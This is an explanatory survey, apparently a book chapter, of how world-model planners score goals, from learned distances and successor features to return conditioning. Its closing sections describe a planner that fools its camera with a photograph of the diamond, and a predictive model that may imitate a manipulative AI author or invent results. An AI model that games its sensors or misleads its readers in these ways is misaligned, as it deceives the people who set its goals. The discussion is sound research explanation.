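Counting the steps between two frames of a recording requires no reward labels. An agent that goes from frame 10 to frame 40 has taken 30 steps, so the shortest route between those two states takes at most 30. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) trains a small directed distance to match these counts while training LeWM's encoder and predictor. It also pushes apart states from different recordings, because the network would otherwise see only pairs with a known route between them. Some states from different recordings are actually close together, so a few of the training signals are wrong.

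On held-out Push-T demonstrations, the learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.95 with elapsed steps, compared with 0.65 for LeWM's latent distance. Using the learned distance as the score raised success in Two-Room from 97.4% to 100%. For tasks with contact between objects, Bai and Xiong kept the ordinary latent distance as the score and used the step counts only to train the encoder. This still raised success at moving a cube by 14.2 percentage points.

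The step counts depend on how direct the recorded routes are. If one recording takes 22 steps to get through the door and another takes 60, a network fitted to both will predict something in between. The recursion for *D* can find shorter routes by joining the first half of one recording to the second half of another. But it takes a minimum over actions, so it favours actions whose step counts the network underestimates, and such errors are likely for actions that the recordings don't contain.

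Yu and Ye use only the order of the frames. They take three frames from a recording and train a distance *d* by penalising

$$\max\big(0,\; m + d(z_t, z_{t+k}) - d(z_t, z_{t+k+\Delta})\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the distance from the first frame to the last exceeds the distance from the first to the middle by at least the margin *m*. The encoder and predictor stay frozen, and the new network has only 180,000 parameters. The table compares its success rates with those of LeWM's own distance and H-JEPA, the hierarchical planner described earlier.

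| Task | LeWM's distance | Time-to-Goal | H-JEPA, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with a four-legged robot | 18% | 59% | 73% |
| Four rooms with distracting details | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| Push-T | 40% | 51% | 17% |
| Moving a cube | 32% | 63% | 60% |

On the cube task, Yu and Ye also shortened the rollout from four predictor steps to two, so the gain may not come entirely from the new score. When the planner averaged the score over the entire rollout instead of using only the end, success with the cube fell to 4%. The gripper has to approach and grasp the cube first, and the learned distance can remain large while it does so.

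In the maze, a distance trained on the order of frames reached 59% without any sub-goals, whereas in the earlier H-JEPA experiments a better distance without sub-goals helped little. Better scoring can therefore replace a good part of the hierarchy. But the distance is still symmetric and needs recordings in which later frames are usually further along. In a recording of an agent pacing back and forth, elapsed time is a poor measure of progress.

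### From a few rewarded examples to a score for every state

Sometimes a person has no single goal state but can say how good a few example states are. The successor representation, which according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes back to a 1993 paper by Peter Dayan, turns such ratings into a score for every state. It separates where the agent will go from how good those places are. For a fixed policy *π*, it stores the expected number of future visits to each state *s′*, with later visits discounted:

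$$M^\pi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=s')\Big], \qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M^\pi(s,s')\,r(s').$$

The symbol **1** is 1 when the agent is in *s′* and 0 otherwise, and *r*(*s′*) is the reward there. Suppose an agent walks from A to B to C and then stays at C, and *γ* is 0.5. Starting from A, the discounted visits are 1 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5 to C. If the reward is 1 at C and 0 elsewhere, the value of A is 0.5. If the reward at B then changes to −1, the value of A becomes 0, and the agent can calculate this without learning anything new about how it moves.

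A fixed policy is a serious restriction, because these values describe the agent's present habits and not what it could achieve. Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, learn a whole family of policies along with their future visits. As *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) describes them, they factor the visits into a forward part *F* for the current state and a backward part *B* for the target state. If *ρ*(*s′*) is the share of state *s′* in the data, the approximation is

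$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

The vector *z* selects a policy from the family. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over all target states gives

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[B(s)\,r(s)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r,$$

where *Q* is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after action *a*. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this recovers the optimal value for any bounded reward. That guarantee requires an exact factorisation, which a learned network only approximates.

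In practice, somebody trains *F* and *B* on transitions without rewards, rates a sample of states, and averages *B* times the rating. Suppose *B* consists of two numbers, one for warmth and one for the lamp. A tenant rates four photographs of the living room:

| Photograph | *B* | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, lamp on | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Warm, lamp off | (2, −1) | 1 |
| Cold, lamp on | (−2, 1) | 0 |
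| Cold, lamp off | (−2, −1) | 0 |

The average is *z* = (1, 0), which no longer includes the lamp. Suppose *F* is (3, 1) for running the heater and (1, 6) for running the lamp, ignoring for simplicity that *F* also depends on *z*. The heater then scores 3 and the lamp 1. If the tenant had supplied only the first photograph, *z* would be (2, 1), the heater would score 7 and the lamp 8, and the agent would wrongly run the lamp, as a planner with a single goal photograph would.

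The resulting values rank actions, so an agent can act on them without searching over rollouts. A planner could also use them to score the last state of a rollout. Training is much harder, though, because the networks must cover many policies at once and learn from data that include the relevant places and actions. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of errors when training extrapolates beyond the recorded data. The vector *z* also carries limited information about the reward. Two rewards with the same average *z* lead to the same behaviour, so if *B* doesn't distinguish an intact vase from a broken one, ratings can't teach the agent to avoid breaking it.

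### Fitting a goal cost to planning experience

Another approach is to keep an existing latent distance and correct it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, tried this in an environment much like the wall example, with a ball in one of two rooms and a door between them. They rendered the ball at every legal position and used a frozen image encoder, I-JEPA, to compare each image with the goal image. The distance was low around the goal but did not reliably favour the route through the door.

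Their correction is a small network, the adapter, which alters the latent states just before the planner compares them. The predictor still receives the original states. At first the adapter changes nothing, so the planner uses the raw distance, which works only near the goal. They therefore start the ball near the goal, record what the planner does and train the adapter on the results. Then they start the ball a little further away and repeat with the updated adapter.

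For two observations from a successful run, an earlier one *e* and a later one *l*, the training penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\; m + c(l,g) - c(e,g)\big),$$

where *c* is the adapted cost to the goal *g*. The later observation should cost less. The researchers cut out loops in which the ball returns to an earlier position, and they also use failed runs by ranking their observations according to how close they come to successful routes. In the two-room environment, training took 6,121 runs towards 12 goals, and the ball reached the goal in 5,721 of them.

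With ten new goals, success rose from 27 to 49 of 50 trials. Most of the gain came from trials that began in the other room, where success rose from 6 to 24 of 25. In a U-shaped maze, success rose from 41 to 48 of 50. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also moved the wall and door without retraining the adapter. The adapter's score ranked 85.8% of pairs of positions correctly by walking distance, compared with 71.9% for the raw distance. They did not run the planner in these layouts, so this shows only that the score transfers.

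The method requires an agent that can practise, a signal that indicates when it has succeeded, and a way to start it at chosen distances from the goal. The last requirement is the hardest to meet outside a small maze. If ten starting values per coordinate are enough, a ball on a plane needs 100 starting positions, while an object with three coordinates for position and three for rotation needs a million.

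### Keeping only the predictable directions

Jang and Ryoo's projection needs no practice runs. It removes noise from LeWM's distance by keeping only the latent directions that change predictably. They fit the matrix *A* jointly to recorded transitions over one to four predictor steps. They also require *AA*<sup>⊤</sup> = *A*<sup>⊤</sup>*A*, so that the most predictable directions stay the same however far ahead the planner looks. With ten-step rollouts, success rose from 60% to 96.7% in Two-Room and from 42% to 96.7% in a U-shaped maze. A matrix fitted without either this requirement or the one that keeps the noise variance from becoming negative reached 82% in Two-Room and 42% in the maze.

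Jang and Ryoo also fitted a step-count distance like Bai and Xiong's to the same frozen models. Averaged over six environments, it outperformed the projection by only 0.9 points with the standard rollouts and 1.7 points with the longer ones, even though its training also used the number of elapsed steps.

Whether the projection helps depends on how the encoder was regularised. When Jang and Ryoo trained models for Two-Room with other safeguards against collapse, the projection still helped if the safeguard pushed the latent states towards a fixed distribution. Success stayed at 52% for a model that had no such term. The method also requires choosing how many directions to keep, which Jang and Ryoo did by running trials and counting successes.

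Predictable directions are not always relevant. The fit ignores actions, so it could keep a direction that tracks the daylight in the living room, which changes smoothly but can't be affected by any plan. The fit also doesn't solve the wall example, because even a noise-free position puts the agent only 2 units from the goal. In the harder tests, the planner looked 50 control steps ahead, which was probably far enough to find a way around most walls by search.

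### Reshaping the representation

SCALE, the method of Hu and colleagues, changes the latent states themselves during training. It takes pairs of images, half from the same clip and half from different episodes. For each pair, it calculates the squared distance between the latent states and the squared distance between the true values of selected task variables, such as an object's position and rotation. The added training term is 1 minus the correlation between these two sets of distances, so images that differ more in the selected variables move further apart in latent space. Planning afterwards uses images alone and takes no extra time.

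A control model received the same variables but was trained only to make them easy to read out from the latent state. The table gives success rates averaged over five search budgets.

| Task | LeWM | With readout training | With SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 73.3% |
| Moving a cube | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
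| Two-Room | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| Maze | 80.9% | 78.7% | 83.4% | 90.4% |

SCALE beat plain LeWM on every task and the readout control on all but Push-T, though the gains were modest outside Two-Room. This supports the argument that information must be present and also affect the distance. DINO-WM was still better at navigation, but it plans far more slowly.

SCALE needs the true variables for every training image, which a simulator provides but ordinary video lacks. Someone also has to choose which variables to use, and Hu and colleagues left out velocities, so their choice would not suit a task that depends on speed. If the variables are positions, the training target is again straight-line distance, by which the agent in the wall example counts as close to its goal.

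Hara and Suzuki choose the variables from the benchmark's definition of success and train the latent state so that they can be predicted from it. Without this training, the best linear estimate of the hand's position in a block-stacking task was off by 3.2 centimetres, more than the 2 centimetres allowed for success. Training on the hand's position cut the error to 0.14 centimetres but did not raise the success rate. Training on both the hand and the block raised success from 30% to 35%. Gains on three other manipulation tasks were similar. The researchers excluded mazes and other tasks with walls. Zhu and colleagues instead train the latent state to predict the bounding boxes of important objects, which an object detector can supply for ordinary video.

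Straightening changes the representation without such variables by penalising turns in the latent path of a recording. This brings the straight-line distance between two states closer to the length of the path between them. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) reports consistent gains on two-dimensional goal-reaching tasks. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) found that adding the penalty to LeWM helped most on the cube and Two-Room tasks.

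### Success classifiers and reward heads

With enough labels, a score needs no distance at all. A success classifier learns from states that people or a simulator have marked as successes and failures. In its simplest form, it computes

$$P(\text{success}\mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top z + b)}},$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. A tenant who marks warm rooms as successes with the lamp on and with the lamp off teaches the classifier to ignore the lamp. But if every successful example happens to have the lamp on, the classifier may learn to look for the lamp, and a search may find states that it wrongly accepts.

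A classifier of finished states doesn't help the agent at the wall either. Neither (4, 0) nor (4, 5) is a success, so both score close to zero. To guide a short search, the model has to predict whether the agent will succeed later. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to do this for physics puzzles. The model receives an image and a proposed action, and returns a probability of success with a description of the predicted outcome. The labels come from running actions in a simulator. A separate policy model proposes actions, and the search uses the predicted probabilities to choose among them.

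Xu and colleagues also average the prediction over slightly altered actions. If a shot has a predicted success rate of 90% at 40 degrees but 20% at 39 and 41, its average is 43%, so a shot with a predicted rate of 60% at all three angles is the safer choice. The full system solved 71% of the tasks in a billiards environment not used in training. The policy model, which was separately trained on success and failure, contributed to that result, so it doesn't show how well the predicted probability would work as a score for another planner.

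A reward head predicts a number for each state along the rollout instead of a single probability. Planners usually combine it with a value head *V̂*, which estimates the reward that will follow after the rollout ends:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}\,\hat r(\hat z_k) + \gamma^H\,\hat V(\hat z_H).$$

If the only reward is at the goal, every five-step plan at the wall has a predicted reward of zero. The value head has to distinguish between these plans, which it does by giving (4, 5) a value of 0.42 and (4, 0) a value of 0.32. This is the same steps-to-goal value as before, but learned from rewards. Reward heads can also encode a preference for moving slowly, but, as with MuZero, a new goal requires new rewards and more training.

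### LeCun's fixed and trainable costs

In his 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes that an agent should keep what it ultimately cares about apart from what it learns about getting there. His cost module adds two parts:

$$C(s) = C_{\text{fixed}}(s) + C_{\text{trained}}(s).$$

The agent's cost has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part, the critic. Designers write the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. The critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow from a state by comparing past states in the agent's memory with the costs that came afterwards. For a delivery robot, the intrinsic cost might rise when the battery is nearly empty. The critic could then learn that a long corridor without a charger is a bad place to be with 15% battery left, even though that level is not low enough to raise the intrinsic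 cost.

In the wall example, the fixed cost could be 1 for every step the agent spends away from the goal. A well-trained critic would then estimate the number of steps remaining, an estimate the short search lacked. The critic can be trained with any of the learning methods above. Its mistakes do not change the definition of the goal, but they can still lead the agent to act against it, because the planner minimises the sum of the fixed cost and the critic's estimate.

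LeCun's paper is a proposal and reports no experiments with this module. The fixed part is easy to build when it reads a sensor, such as a battery gauge. A fixed penalty for breaking vases is harder because it has to identify the vase in the latent state. If an engineer writes a formula that reads the vase's condition from the seventeenth latent number, further training of the encoder may change what that number represents, and the formula would then no longer measure the vase's condition.

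## Generating plans by conditioning on success

The planners described so far propose plans, predict the results and score them. A model of whole trajectories can produce a plan without this separate search. It learns from recordings of situations, actions and outcomes. A user then specifies an outcome, and the model generates actions like those that accompanied it in the recordings. For example, if the heater was running on most evenings when the living room was warm by nine, a model trained on recordings of those evenings will mostly generate "heater on" when the user sets the outcome to "warm by nine".

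### Planning as inference

Researchers have treated planning as a problem of probabilistic inference since at least 2003, according to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives the method by adding a yes-or-no success variable to every time step. Its probability is *e<sup>r</sup>*, where *r* is the reward at that step. The probability of success at every step is the product of these terms, or *e<sup>R</sup>*, where *R* is the total reward. Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability, but a designer can ensure that by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. Bayes' rule then gives

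$$P(\text{plan}\mid\text{success}) = \frac{P(\text{plan})\,P(\text{success}\mid\text{plan})}{P(\text{success})} \;\propto\; P(\text{plan})\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{R}\mid\text{plan}\big].$$

*P*(plan) is the prior, the probability of the plan before anyone conditions on success. The expectation averages over the results the plan might have.

For the living room, let *R* be the negative of the number of degrees the room ends below 20. The table compares a uniform prior over the four two-hour plans with a prior based on the habits of a household that seldom heats for two hours.

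| Plan | *R* | *e<sup>R</sup>* | Even prior: before → after | Household's habits: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat for two hours | 0 | 1 | 25% → 91% | 1% → 23% |
| Heat for one hour (two plans) | −3 | 0.050 | 50% → 9% | 66% → 75% |
| Leave the heater off | −6 | 0.0025 | 25% → 0.2% | 33% → 2% |

With the household's habits as the prior, the model will probably generate a plan that heats for only one hour. Dividing the rewards by a number below 1, called the temperature, gives them more weight relative to the prior. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the two-hour plan from 23% to 86%. MPPI, the search that averages sampled plans, gives those plans weights of the same form.

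The condition now specifies the goal, so a tenant who wants to store wine needs a different *R*. Even when the condition is just "success", someone has to decide which recordings count as successes.

### Models that take the outcome as an input

The early systems conditioned on a number measuring reward. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) treats a mediocre attempt as a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result, so a model can learn from every recorded attempt if it also receives the reward. The best-known system of this kind, the Decision Transformer (2021), reads a sequence of returns, states and actions and learns to predict the next action. Each return is the sum of the rewards still to come. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally start the model with a return above the theoretical maximum to get good behaviour.

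Researchers later applied the same idea to diffusion models, which start with random numbers and remove noise over many steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Such a model generates all the steps of a plan together, so a goal at the end can shape the beginning. A designer can also strengthen the condition while the model generates:

$$\hat p(a) \propto p(a)\left(\frac{p(a\mid I)}{p(a)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

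Here *I* is the condition and *β* is its strength. If an action makes up 50% of all recordings and 70% of the good ones, the model generates it 70% of the time with *β* = 1 and 84% of the time with *β* = 2.

This formula comes from a robot system by the company Physical Intelligence, which generates short sequences of actions with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π<sup>∗</sup><sub>0.6</sub>*, trained a network to estimate from camera images and an instruction how many steps remain until success. They then calculated each action's advantage, which is how much better things went after it than the network had predicted. The robot's policy receives the advantage as a yes-or-no input. It trains on demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts, including the failures, and during use the input can stay at "yes".

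On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the robot's rate of completing tasks and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Conditioning was not the only cause of these gains, since human corrections and new practice data also contributed, but Amin and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed a more conventional policy-gradient method.

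The "yes" label marks an action as good only relative to the other recorded actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, uses a version of this method as a baseline and labels an action positive if its advantage is above the 70th percentile. If nearly all the recorded attempts are clumsy, an action can be labeled positive just for being less clumsy than most.

A video model can also generate plans. Given the current image and an instruction, it generates a clip of the instruction being carried out. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, then estimates which action leads from each frame to the next. The video model can learn from recordings that don't include action labels, so only the second network needs robot data. But if the clip shows a cup rising before the gripper touches it, the second network will still return an action, and that action won't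 lift the cup. In the WISER test described earlier, generated clips looked plausible but didn't follow the commanded movements.

World-action models generate future images and actions in one network, which avoids the separate second step. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) builds on one such model, Cosmos Policy, which normally needs about 24 GPU-hours of training to learn a new task. The paper's method leaves the policy unchanged and lets it retrieve a similar demonstration, which provides the rough movement. The policy then adjusts that movement to the robot. The user specifies success with an example instead of a number. The reduction in training comes from retrieval, so it isn't evidence that generating images improves the actions.

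### When success was luck

Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 5. The gamble pays only 1 on average, but a model trained on equal numbers of each choice will always gamble when conditioned on a return of 10, because the safe option never pays 10.

Exponential weighting gives nearly the same result. The average of *e<sup>R</sup>* is 0.1 × *e*<sup>10</sup> + 0.9 ≈ 2,204 for the gamble and *e*<sup>5</sup> ≈ 148 for the safe option, so the gamble gets 94% of the probability. (Subtracting 10 from every payoff to make the rewards non-positive doesn't change this percentage.) A lower temperature brings the gamble's share closer to 100%.

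Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as the choice of action. Among successful gambles, weighted this way, the chance of having won is 99.96% instead of 10%. Levine explains the resulting risk-seeking as an assumption that the agent can influence random events in its environment, subject to a penalty. The problem disappears when every action has a certain result, because there is no randomness to influence.

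Paster, McIlraith and Ba showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) that more data doesn't help. They built a game with one safe action worth 1 and two gambles with lower averages. A return-conditioned model averaged −0.02, although the safe action was always available. They point out that this weakness had not shown up in most benchmarks of the time because the environments were nearly deterministic. The habit of requesting an impossibly high return makes the problem worse, because the recordings closest to the request may be the luckiest ones.

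### Taking the luck out of the condition

Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets the inference change only the policy. The best policy then maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. For a single choice with an even prior, each option's weight changes from the average of *e<sup>R</sup>* to *e* raised to the average of *R*. The weights become *e*<sup>1</sup> for the gamble and *e*<sup>5</sup> for the safe option, so the gamble's share falls from 94% to 1.8%. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) applies the same idea to whole policies, weighting each by the exponential of its expected return.

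Paster and colleagues instead change the number the model receives. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and gives each trajectory the average return of its group. Training favours groups that help predict the agent's actions but not the outcomes of random events. In the example, all the gambles end up in one group with an average return of 1, so conditioning on 5 selects the safe option. ESPER reached the maximum score of 1 in the gambling game. It also improved on return conditioning in Connect Four, from 0.80 to 0.99, and in the puzzle game 2048, from 0.57 to 0.81.

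The result depends on how the trajectories are grouped. If one group contains mainly the winning gambles, its average is close to 10 and the error returns. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) raises this objection, arguing that learned groups can still carry information about chance that no policy can reproduce. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) also relabels recorded trajectories, but for games with an opponent and random events.

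A simpler correction comes from Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and label each recording a success with a probability equal to its payoff. A win of 10 always counts as a success, and a safe 5 counts half the time. Imitating the successes then gives

$$\pi_{+}(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)},$$

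where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the policy that produced the recordings. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.1 and the safe option with probability 0.5, so the gamble's share falls from one half to one sixth.

| Method, starting from an even choice | Share of gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 50% | 3.00 |
| Condition on a return of 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Exponential weighting | 94% | 1.25 |
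| Random success labels, one round | 17% | 4.33 |
| Random success labels, two rounds | 4% | 4.85 |
| Exponential of the average payoff | 1.8% | 4.93 |
| Condition on a group average of 5 | 0% | 5.00 |

Russo proves that exact conditioning on such labels never makes a policy worse. In a one-step choice, the relative improvement equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success probabilities to their mean. In the example this is (0.2/0.3)<sup>2</sup>, or 44%, which matches the rise from 3 to 4.33. The improvement can be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the success rate of an even mixture from 50% to 50.005%, a hundredth of the gain from always choosing the better action.

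A strict threshold for success can make conditioning less cautious, but the right threshold depends on how the payoffs vary, which a designer may not know in advance. Russo considers 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 and often pay close to 0 or 1, while one reliably pays about 0.9. If outcomes are randomly labelled as successes with probability proportional to their payoff, conditioning on success raises the chance of choosing the reliable option only from 1% to 1.8%. Counting only payoffs above a fairly high threshold as successes favours that option much more strongly. If the threshold is too high, however, the volatile options pass it more often than the reliable one, and the average payoff falls.

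The advantage labels of Amin and colleagues reduce the role of luck in another way, because their value network learns an average over many attempts. But a lucky event between an action and the next value estimate they use can still make a bad action's label positive.

### Preferences as expected observations

Active inference, a theory that began as an account of the brain, also treats choosing an action as inference. The designer writes the agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, as if the agent already expected to see what it should bring about. In the living room, the distribution *p̃* might give a thermometer reading of 20 degrees a probability of 0.9 and a reading of 14 degrees a probability of 0.01. The preference part of a plan's cost is

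$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \tilde p(o)\mid \text{plan}\big].$$

A plan that is certain to end at 20 degrees gets a penalty of 0.1, and one that is certain to end at 14 gets a penalty of 4.6. The usual versions also reward information gain, so an agent may check the thermometer before it adjusts the heater.

The distribution *p̃* represents preferences rather than forecasts, so a household that never heats its living room could still have a *p̃* that favours 20 degrees. Setting *r* = ln *p̃*(*o*) turns the distribution into an ordinary reward. This part of the objective avoids the gambler's error because the logarithm is inside the average. Other forms of planning as inference make this error, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* describes how adding an entropy term to their objective corrects it, so that the inference maximises expected reward.

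### Acting by predicting an agent

Luck in the environment can mislead a conditioned model, and so can its way of choosing actions, which is to predict what an agent in its training data would do. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) examines two errors that this causes even when the predictions are perfect.

The first problem, which Ortega and colleagues described in 2021, is that the model treats its own actions as evidence of things nobody observed. Suppose an expert trader uses information missing from the recordings to buy before a stock rises and sell before it falls, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on these recordings can't tell which way the stock will move, so it buys or sells at random and then predicts a profit either way. As in the braking example, seeing an action and choosing it have different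 implications, but here the misleading action is the model's own output. Similarly, a language model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a paper may then write as if it had looked the name up.

Douglas and colleagues tested this with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code and never flip a switch unnecessarily. A small transformer trained on their games learned the ten fixed digits, then flipped some of the other five switches and predicted that the lock would open.

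Further training on the model's own games, including its failures, reduced the gap between its predictions of the lock opening and the true probabilities from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mostly learned to predict failure rather than avoid it. The expert games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random play succeeded in 0.05% of games.

Douglas and colleagues call the second error predictor-policy incoherence. The model chooses its present action as if a less competent agent would choose the later ones. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Picking three diamonds always wins, picking a heart first wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and any other sequence loses.

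Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time and those who start with a heart win half the time. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so a model conditioned on winning will start with a heart in two thirds of games. If it starts with a diamond, however, conditioning on winning makes it pick diamonds for the next two cards, and it always wins. The model usually chooses the worse opening because the players in its training data usually followed a diamond with the wrong cards.

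### Training on the model's own successes

In the card game, a model that trains on its own winning games gradually corrects this error. Its first version starts with a diamond one third of the time. It wins all of those games and half of the games it starts with a heart, so its winning games are equally likely to start with either suit. Each round of training on the winning games doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, and the chance of winning rises from 67% to 75%, 83% and 90%.

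Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if the first policy gives every action some probability in every state and each round of conditioning is exact. They also trained a transformer on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. When conditioned on winning, it got the following scores against an opponent that moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win:

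| Training | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After one round on its own games | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The model always moved first in the games used for further training, so its improvement when moving second must have carried over from those games. When the model moved first, the researchers' measure of incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. This is consistent with their theorem, which guarantees coherence only in the limit. The experiment therefore shows that the extra training improved play, but it doesn't confirm that incoherence had been limiting the model's performance.

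Convergence to this limit can be slow. With Russo's two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, the better one takes about 230 rounds to reach a 99% share. He also warns that the method has no built-in exploration, so a policy that has stopped trying an action may never rediscover it. If the data are refreshed after every small update, the procedure becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so repeated conditioning is a gradual form of reward optimisation.

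Retraining also can't fix a badly chosen success condition. If success means a payoff of 10, another round of training on the model's successes will include only gambles that won.

### Conditioning a powerful predictor

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) considers conditioning as a way to get useful work from very capable language models. It proposes treating such a model as a predictor of what will appear in its data, and having it predict the work of capable humans. For example, a user could condition the model on a research project starting today and have it predict the report written a year later.

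"Conditioning Predictive Models" argues mainly that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a system that only predicts than one that reliably pursues a complicated human goal. The approach is also meant to let people use the predictor without first learning to read its internal knowledge. The paper concludes that conditioning is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly better work from large language models, provided that the model is a predictor and people choose the conditions carefully.

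A user can condition the model only on observations, such as a document with a certain title. When Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote that the report contained a full solution. The second condition made a claim of success more likely, but this is not evidence that the model searched harder for a solution. The model might also treat a remarkable document as fiction or as a test prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labelling the training data with real dates and web addresses, so that a user can condition on a reliable source.

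They consider it a much more serious problem that the most likely author of an extraordinary document may not be human. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by humans if it dates from 1990, but almost certainly by a computer if it dates from 2022. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to humans publishing a certain result within a year, and 1 in 100,000 to a hostile AI publishing something that looks the same in order to manipulate its readers. If such a document appears, the probability that the AI wrote it is about 9%. If the result is so hard that the humans' chance is only 1 in 10 million, and the AI's chance stays the same, that probability rises to about 99%. As with the gamble, a more demanding condition makes a different kind of explanation the most likely one.

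This can be dangerous even if the predictor is neither hostile nor superhuman, because an imperfect imitation of a manipulative author could still mislead people. Hubinger and colleagues add that the danger is greatest where the method would be most useful. If hostile AI is unlikely in the predicted future, the predictions are fairly safe, but they are also less needed because that future was already fairly safe. To reduce the overall risk, users would have to find conditions that make human authorship much more likely without making the result less useful.

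Restricting predictions to the present rules out some future AIs as possible authors, but it also limits the model to work that somebody could plausibly produce today. Asking for more advanced work makes the condition improbable again. The approach therefore seems most defensible for work only slightly beyond what people already do, where a human is still the most likely author.

The findings of Douglas and colleagues raise a separate difficulty. A human researcher runs experiments and reads the results, but a model predicting that researcher may write down results it never obtained and then rely on them. Training the model on its own outputs with real feedback would reduce this error, but it would also optimise the system for success and weaken the argument that it merely predicts. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes leave both errors in place to limit what a simulated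 agent can do. That would make the system less dangerous but also less reliable as a researcher.

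## Goals about the world and goals about observations

Nearly all the scores so far depend on what a camera would show, or on a latent state that an encoder could compute from the camera's image. The person who sets the goal usually cares about the things in front of the camera. While the camera works, its image matches those things. But a planner searches for any actions that raise its score, and sometimes it can do this more easily by altering the image than by making the change the person wanted.

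### The diamond vault

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system operates the locks, sensors and other devices in a vault to protect a diamond from thieves. A learned predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, given its images so far and a sequence of actions. The plans themselves can be too complicated for people to follow, so people judge some of the forecast videos instead. Another model learns to predict these judgments, and a planner searches for the actions whose forecast video has the best predicted judgment.

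Suppose thieves may come tonight and the planner compares two plans, one to lock the inner doors and the other to leave them open and hang a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The probabilities here are invented.

| Plan | Camera shows a diamond in the morning | Diamond is in the vault in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 95% | 95% |
| Hang the photograph | 99% | 40% |

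If plans are scored on the morning's image, the planner will choose the photograph over the lock, because the photograph more reliably produces a high-scoring image. The predictor forecasts both outcomes correctly, so a more accurate predictor would not help. Examining the image more closely won't help either if the photograph is good enough.

More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues recommend using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, since a planner capable of sophisticated plans might fool every sensor. They also think the owner would be in a bad position if protecting the diamond from the vault's own security system meant continually adding sensors.

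Scoring latent states instead of images doesn't necessarily help. If the photograph and the diamond look the same to the camera, an encoder like LeWorldModel's gives them the same latent state, and a predictor trained to match that encoder predicts that both plans end in that state. The score has to depend on a latent variable, a quantity that explains the images without appearing in them, such as whether the diamond is still there. Tracking this variable can help a model with memory predict later images, because the theft will affect them, for example when somebody takes the photograph down.

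### The delusion box

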